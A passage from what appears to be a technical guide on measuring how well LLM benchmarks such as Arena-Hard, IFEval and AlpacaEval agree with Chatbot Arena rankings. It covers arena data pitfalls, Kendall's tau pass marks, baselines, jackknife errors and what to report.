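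Before calculating tau, a tester has to confirm that both rankings used the same version of each model with the same settings, because these differences often don't appear in the model's name. In September 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to the Text board at its "high" reasoning setting, but to the web development board at "max". Scores can also depend on where a model is hosted. In August, Arena replaced two image models' scores from an outside hosting service with scores from the models' native endpoints.

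System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, are harder to check. As of 30 April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed providers to choose a system prompt for a public model. The October version no longer mentions this. A benchmark that calls the same model without that prompt could get noticeably different answers.

### Unequal sampling

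Singh and colleagues found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. One Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of battles on its busiest day in their sample. The highest daily figure for any model from Reka or the Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%. These daily maximums exaggerate the difference, because each day's sample had only 100 to 200 battles and the highest of many noisy figures is usually too high.

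The totals are more reliable. Proprietary models received an estimated 61.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. If the remaining 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source model.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%, so this part of the dispute is mostly about which models count as open.

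Appearing in more battles makes a model's Bradley-Terry score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. In July 2025, Arena improved the weighting that corrects for uneven numbers of battles, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

### What happens when models leave

Retiring models can do more harm to the ranking. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 models hardly appeared in battles, but only 47 models were officially listed as retired. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently removed, but their breakdown by licence adds up to 205 only if it includes officially retired models, which leaves about 167 silent removals. The difference between licence groups was fairly small, with about 80% of proprietary models inactive or retired, compared with 88% to 89% of models in the two open groups.

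A retired model's score is based on old prompts, but the prompts people submit keep changing. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Suppose an old model won 50% of its battles against a third model before it was retired, but would win 64% on today's prompts. A new model wins 57% against the same opponent on today's prompts. The leaderboard will put the new model 49 points ahead of the old one, although the old one would lead by 51 on today's prompts. A benchmark that matched current use would correctly rank the old model higher, but comparing it with the leaderboard would count this as an error.

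Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect with four models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks was changing, the final ranking was different from the ranking when they kept all four.

Removals can also weaken the links between models, since the Bradley-Terry model relies on shared opponents. If the models fall into two groups that never meet, or one group wins every battle between them, it can't place one group relative to the other. With only a few battles between the groups, the estimated gap is imprecise. If the only link is 100 battles between two evenly matched models, one from each group, the gap has a 95% interval of about ±68 points. An error in the gap moves a whole group up or down, which can reverse the order of many pairs.

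Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of seven models and found that sparse links between the models put four of them in the wrong place. They did not show that the real leaderboard had become this sparse. Arena still counts retired models' old battles, which preserves the links, but those battles used older prompts.

### Training on arena data

Developers whose models run on their own servers receive the prompts that arena users send to those models. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one model variant to 19.4% with three. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

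To test how much arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of arena data in the training mix. They measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
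|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. LMArena correctly objected that Arena-Hard relies on an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of arena data from that of realistic chat prompts in general, because the rest of the training mix was a different kind of data.

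But the result matters for agreement tests that use Arena-Hard as the target benchmark. Its prompts come from the arena, so training on arena data could raise a model in both rankings. The rankings would then agree partly because some developers had more arena data than others. Testing the same models on a benchmark with no arena prompts would help reveal this.

### Vote manipulation

Someone could also try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested how deliberate changes to the data affected rankings in seven sets of paired comparisons, including the Chatbot Arena votes that Huang, Shen and colleagues had tested earlier. In five of the seven, changing fewer than 1% of the results was enough to replace the top model. Small, targeted changes also lowered Kendall's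 tau between the altered and original rankings, while the same number of random changes barely affected it.

Replacing a model by a margin larger than the confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average, which is another reason to take those intervals into account. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing certain influential models could reorder much of the ranking. Their study measures what someone who can see and alter the data could do, and is not evidence that anyone has manipulated the live leaderboard.

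Singh and colleagues list bot detection, limits on votes from one network address, and checks for malicious users among Arena's defences. Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Filtering out conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name removes less than 4% of votes, and limiting very common prompts removes about 10%. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings changed very little.

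### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena's paying customers include companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep large developers happy, although Arena also depends on the public trusting its rankings. The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end before the service began, so they can't show whether it has had any effect.

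Arena's rules offer some protection by making the ranking code and part of the data public, and by requiring Arena to publish the score of any released model it starts testing, whatever the result. But outsiders can't recalculate the whole leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that the public data leave out battles with unreleased models, and Arena guarantees only that at least 20% of battles will be between public models.

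### What Arena has changed

LMArena promised in its reply that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" tag it introduced in September 2025 covers more models, because it applies to any model first tested anonymously, but its threshold is vaguer, requiring only "enough fresh votes".

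After the Maverick case, Arena tightened the rules for models that join the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
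|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Results go privately to the developer, which can also withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
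| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battles |

Private scores are still the main point of dispute. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Willison objects that developers who can test dozens of variants and hide all but the best have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public could use the hidden scores to judge how well each company is really doing. In their late-2025 NeurIPS slides, Singh and colleagues still presented all four of their main findings, on private testing, unequal sampling, training on arena data and retired models.

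### Checks to make before using the ranking

Most of these problems are invisible on the leaderboard itself, but a tester can find out whether they would change the result.

1. Write down the exact version, reasoning setting, system prompt and host of every model on both sides, as far as they are known. Leave out any model that clearly doesn't match.
2. Calculate tau with and without models whose scores are preliminary.
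3. Find out which models Arena has retired. If enough public votes are available, refit the ranking using only votes from a period when all the models were active. Otherwise, calculate tau again without the retired ones.
4. Lower the scores of models that probably went through private testing by 10 to 15 points, and see how much tau changes. This covers luck in picking the best of 10 to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but not a real advantage with arena voters.
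5. Leave out one developer at a time. For Arena-Hard and the 23 models in the worked example, tau is 0.77. Without Google's six models it is 0.70, and without Meta's six it is 0.84. This doesn't show that either company did anything wrong, because leaving out models also changes the model mix, but it does show how much the result depends on each company.
6. Read Arena's changelog for the months before the ranking's date. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Rankings from before and after such a change can differ even if voters' preferences haven't.

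## Deciding whether a benchmark agrees, and reporting the result

Many papers judge agreement by a fixed pass mark, usually 0.7 or 0.8, which for tau allows disagreement on up to 15% or 10% of model pairs. Whether that is good enough depends on the benchmark's purpose and the models compared, so no single mark suits every test. Applying the same mark to different statistics can also give different results. With a mark of 0.8, Arena-Hard would pass on the 23 models by its Spearman correlation but fail by tau.

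Other papers treat statistical significance as the pass mark. *League of LLMs* (2025), which has models evaluate one another, calls its rankings "highly consistent" with well-known benchmarks and reports Spearman correlations from 0.71 to 0.93, all with p-values below 0.05. These values are all consistent with a comparison of eight untied models. With eight models, a correlation becomes significant at about 0.71 to 0.74, depending on the method used to calculate the p-value, so the lowest reported correlations barely rule out unrelated rankings.

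It is better to base the threshold on the decision that the benchmark will inform. A team that uses the benchmark to choose between pairs of models can decide what share of wrong choices it will accept. If it accepts one in ten, tau must be at least 0.8, measured on the kind of pairs the team will face. Arena-Hard comes close to 0.8 on all 23 models, but its tau is only 0.31 on the top ten.

### BenchBench's relative pass mark

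*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* proposes comparing a benchmark with its peers. The tester collects the agreement of several other benchmarks with the same reference, then works out how far the target benchmark's tau lies from their mean, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\tau - \text{mean of the other taus}}{\text{standard deviation of the other taus}}$$

The benchmark passes if $z$ is above −1. Unlike a fixed mark, this standard adapts to the models. If they are close competitors, every benchmark's tau falls, and the pass mark falls too.

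For example, six benchmarks in the paper have taus of 0.87, 0.82, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.18, so the pass mark is 0.52. A new benchmark could pass while disagreeing with the arena on 24% of pairs of models. Of the six, only the Open LLM Leaderboard, at 0.36, falls below the pass mark.

That one low value also lowers the pass mark. Without it, the mean rises to 0.77, the standard deviation falls to 0.08, and the pass mark rises to 0.68. AGIEval would then fail, even though its own value would still be 0.66.

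If the taus follow a normal curve, about 84% of benchmarks will pass whatever their overall level of agreement, because 84% of a normal curve lies above a z-score of −1. A benchmark with a tau of 0.25 could pass if the typical tau is 0.30, while one with a tau of 0.87 would fail if the others average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The rule is useful for finding outliers, but passing it doesn't show that agreement is good.

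The comparison is fairest when every benchmark covers the same models, as in the table from Liu and colleagues. The taus between its ten columns of scores and the arena range from 0.54 to 0.77 and give a pass mark of 0.59. Both versions of AlpacaEval fail, with taus of 0.58 and 0.54. But five of the ten columns use Arena-Hard's prompts in some form, so the peers are partly one benchmark counted several times.

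### What high agreement leaves open

Two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same thing, because strong models tend to be strong at most things. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding, long documents and paid professional work. Across the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. A new benchmark of almost any demanding skill would probably agree with these twelve.

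Some benchmarks correlate with tests of seemingly different abilities. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models simulate human behaviour, but its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and only 0.71 with Chatbot Arena. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the headline score, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. One component of that score, specificity (the share of harmless cases that a model correctly lets through), had a correlation of only 0.16, so balanced accuracy may depend more on general ability than specificity does.

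Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. When the researchers separated benchmarks scored by an LLM judge from all the others, sharing that method predicted similar rankings much better than sharing a subject did.

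Builders can test whether a benchmark measures a particular skill by comparing it with an arena's rankings for different skills. Suppose a creative writing benchmark has a tau of 0.75 with the arena's creative writing ranking. The builder should also compare it with the coding ranking, using the same models. If that tau is 0.74, the results show that the benchmark can identify strong models, but not that it measures creative writing. A tau of 0.50 with coding would be much better evidence that it does, provided the coding ranking isn't simply noisier.

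Kendall's tau also does not measure the distances between scores, so a benchmark with a nearly perfect tau can still exaggerate or shrink the gap between two models. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and used it to estimate how fast AI prices fell at constant quality. Removing six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998 between the original and reduced scales. Yet in one version of the price calculation, the removal lowered the estimated price decline from 59% to 32% a year.

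### Baselines to beat

IFEval is a hard baseline for a new benchmark to beat. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, mostly about the form of the answer, such as length or layout. It needs no LLM judge, so it avoids the cost of judging, which is about $20 per model on Arena-Hard.

On the 23 models, Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with the arena of 0.919 for IFEval with lenient grading and 0.880 with strict grading. The correlation for Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from the arena, is 0.905. The IFEval scores printed in the table give a Spearman correlation of 0.90. IFEval has 33 discordant pairs and Arena-Hard has 29, so their tau-b values are 0.73 and 0.77.

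A jackknife shows whether that gap means anything. It leaves out each model in turn, recalculates the difference between the two taus, and estimates the standard error from how much the results vary:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\Delta_{(i)} - \bar{\Delta}\right)^2}$$

Here $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the difference computed without model $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of these values. The standard error is about 0.075, more than twice the gap of 0.03, so we can't tell from these models which of the two benchmarks agrees better with the arena.

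The two benchmarks still aren't interchangeable. Their tau with each other is only 0.68, lower than either one's tau with the arena, so they make different mistakes. A builder can therefore also ask what a new benchmark adds to IFEval. To test this, Liu and colleagues averaged each benchmark's ranks with IFEval's and compared the result with the arena's ranking.

| Benchmark | Spearman alone | Averaged with IFEval | Change from IFEval's 0.919 |
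|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.911 | 0.958 | +0.039 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 | +0.027 |
| AlignEval, Claude version | 0.885 | 0.946 | +0.027 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 | +0.006 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.813 | 0.904 | −0.015 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 | −0.019 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 | −0.028 |

IFEval accounts for nearly all of the 0.925 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard and the GPT-4o judge seem to add something, although with 23 models even their gains are uncertain. Averaging can also help simply by cancelling some random error in both rankings.

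Release date is an even simpler baseline. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) found that the newer of two systems scored higher on a benchmark 64% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of 0.28. In a related test, a regression on release date, developer and clues in the name, such as size or "mini", predicted the higher scorer 74% of the time, a tau of 0.49. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few sample questions and only the names of the systems, was right 82% of the time, a tau of 0.63.

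Claude may have memorized how some of the systems performed. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, its guesses were only 2 percentage points better than ordering the systems by release date. But a reader may remember the same results, and would then learn very little from a new benchmark whose ranking could be guessed from the models' names.

For the 23 models, ranking by month of release gives a tau-b with the arena of 0.43 to 0.53, depending on which versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the table covers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 0.54, does little better than a calendar. Arena-Hard clearly does. To see how much of its agreement remains after allowing for date, a tester can calculate a partial tau:

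$$\tau_{BA \cdot D} = \frac{\tau_{BA} - \tau_{BD}\,\tau_{AD}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{BD}^2)(1-\tau_{AD}^2)}}$$

$B$ stands for the benchmark, $A$ for the arena and $D$ for the release date. For Arena-Hard the result is 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.77 before the adjustment. The lower result shows only that Arena-Hard does more than sort models by age. It isn't the "true" agreement, because newer models really are better and a good benchmark should rank them higher.

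### When the arena helped to build the benchmark

Agreement is weaker evidence when the benchmark is partly derived from its reference. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, for example, by having an LLM score 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and difficulty, then keeping 500. Sharing prompts is reasonable if the aim is to predict the arena's ranking cheaply, but it makes agreement with the arena partly circular as evidence that Arena-Hard measures helpfulness in general.

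Li and colleagues also applied the same selection method to WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from outside the arena. The resulting benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the arena, close to Arena-Hard's 0.932, while 250 random WildChat prompts reached only 0.455. Most of Arena-Hard's agreement therefore doesn't depend on taking prompts from the arena.

A second kind of circularity occurs when builders choose the judge or the settings by looking at agreement. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues compared four judges and a combination of two, and found correlations with the arena of 0.705 for Llama 3 70B, 0.770 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.952 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.965 for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini together. Avoiding Llama 3 was probably a real improvement because the gap is so large, but the difference between the last two could easily be luck.

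The likely gain from luck follows from the calculation for privately tested arena models. Suppose a builder tries ten designs that are equally good, and each measured tau has a standard error of $s$. If the errors have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the best result will exceed the true tau by an average of

$$1.54\, s \sqrt{1-r}$$

The errors in the ten taus are correlated because the designs share the same models and arena ranking, so an unusual set of models raises or lowers all ten together. The jackknife standard error of Arena-Hard's tau on the 23 models is about 0.08. If the errors were independent, the best of ten taus would be 0.12 too high. With a correlation of 0.75, which is more plausible for variants of one benchmark, it would be 0.06 too high. If the designs differ in quality, choosing the best one also brings some real improvement in agreement, but the winning tau will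 still tend to be too high.

The solution is to choose the design on one set of models and report tau on another. The second set should preferably include newer models and models from other developers, since models from one family tend to behave alike. If there are too few models to split, the builder can hold out one developer's models at a time, choose the best design using the rest, and check only the pairs that include a held-out model. The builder has to choose the design from scratch each time, or the results will still depend on models that helped select it.

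The table of 23 models is close to such a test for Arena-Hard, because only two of them, qwen-1.5-72b and tulu-2-dpo-70b, were among the 20 in the original comparison. Tau was 0.80 to 0.87 on the original 20, depending on the arena ranking, and is 0.77 on the 23. Most of the agreement carried over, but the drop doesn't measure overfitting, because the model mix and the references differ.

### Reading a low tau

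A low tau can mean that the benchmark is unreliable, that the benchmark or the reference has a flaw, or that the two measure different abilities. More than one of these may be true. Adding models is worthwhile before looking for the cause. With seven models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two measures of agent safety, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

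**An unreliable benchmark** ranks the same models differently on different samples of its prompts. The simplest check is to split the prompts at random into two halves, rank the models on each, and calculate tau between the two rankings. Suppose the benchmark's tau with the arena is 0.45. If the tau between the halves is 0.50, noise could explain most of the disagreement with the arena. If it is 0.90, the benchmark is consistently measuring something, and adding more prompts won't bring its ranking closer to the arena's.

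Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) use a related check in *BenchBrowser*, a tool that searches more than 20 sets of benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use, such as writing programs. They ranked eight models on the retrieved questions and compared that ranking with one from a dedicated benchmark for the same use. For a baseline, they ranked the models on random subsets of the dedicated benchmark, each the same size as the retrieved set, and compared those rankings with the full benchmark's. If a random subset reaches a tau of 0.85 and the retrieved questions only 0.30, the small number of questions can't explain the gap. The baseline is slightly generous because each subset's questions also count toward the full ranking.

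A flawed benchmark can be very consistent, so splitting it in half won't reveal the problem. A quick test is to add a dummy model that always gives the same answer. On R-Judge, such a dummy scored 0.69 on F1, a common accuracy measure, and beat five of the 21 real models. F1 gives no credit for correctly recognising harmless cases, so the dummy lost little by getting them wrong. Changing the score would fix this without changing the questions.

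Reading a sample of the models' answers helps to find scoring errors. A benchmark that marks correct answers wrong because of their format will disagree with any reference. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with earlier results on the same benchmarks. On four benchmarks that required an answer to match the key exactly, the average Spearman correlation was only 0.25, probably because the models formatted their answers differently without worked examples in the prompt. On the other ten it was 0.74. These figures are rough because the comparison covered three models.

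**A flawed reference** should show up in a comparison with other references. If the benchmark agrees well with a second arena or a suitable capability index, and the first arena agrees poorly with both, the problem is more likely to be in the first arena. Every comparison has to use the same models. The checks on model versions, preliminary scores and retired models may then show the cause.

Builders usually prefer to explain disagreement by saying that their benchmark measures **a different ability**, but that claim needs its own evidence. The benchmark should agree with other tests of the ability it claims to measure, and agree with them more than with tests of anything else. Desai and colleagues quantify this by subtracting the benchmark's average correlation with its own group of tests from its average correlation with a rival group, ignoring the signs of the correlations. A positive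 result suggests that the benchmark is labeled with the wrong ability.

For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the difference was 0.15 in favour of reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Many BBQ questions have "not answerable" as the correct answer, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passed easily, as it was closer to other tests of excessive refusal than to any of three capability groups by at least 0.52.

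This check only works if the benchmarks in the group agree with one another. Benchmarks that Desai and colleagues grouped under refusal or bias often had correlations near zero with one another. Diddee and colleagues found that even tests of the same subject can rank models in opposite orders when one measures recall of facts and the other measures the ability to apply them. Rankings can't settle the matter in such cases, so a benchmark's builder may have to argue from the content of the questions.

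### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a tau, filled in for Arena-Hard and the 23 models.

| Item | Entry for Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Claim | Arena-Hard ranks chat models as arena voters do |
| Target benchmark | 500 prompts, default judge and settings, no style control |
| Reference ranking | Chatbot Arena, style-controlled ranks, 18 April 2025, category not stated |
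| Models | 23 models between 10th and 119th place, chosen for variety and not at random |
| Agreement | Tau-b 0.77, with 223 concordant, 29 discordant and 1 tied pair; Spearman 0.905 |
| Interval for the choice of models | 0.62 to 0.92, from the jackknife |
| Interval for random error, and ceiling | Missing, because the table has no confidence intervals for either ranking |
| Close competitors | Tau 0.31 for the top ten; average of 0.36 for five neighbouring models |
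| Baselines on the same models | IFEval 0.73, length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.54, release month 0.43 to 0.53 |
| Links to the reference | Prompts come from Chatbot Arena |
| Designs tried | At least five judging set-ups, compared on 20 models, two of them among these 23 |
| Largest errors | gemini-1.5-flash, qwen-2.5-72b and mistral-small-24b rank too high |

The jackknife interval treats the 23 models as a random sample from a larger group, which they aren't, so it is only a rough guide. The missing entry is more serious, but builders can usually fill it in from their own results and the arena's published intervals.

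An abstract is too short for the whole table, but it can give the main result and its most important limits: "On 23 models of widely varying strength, Arena-Hard ordered 88% of model pairs the same way as the style-controlled arena ranking (tau-b 0.77). Among the ten strongest models, tau was 0.31. IFEval, which needs no judge, agreed with the arena about as well as Arena-Hard did."
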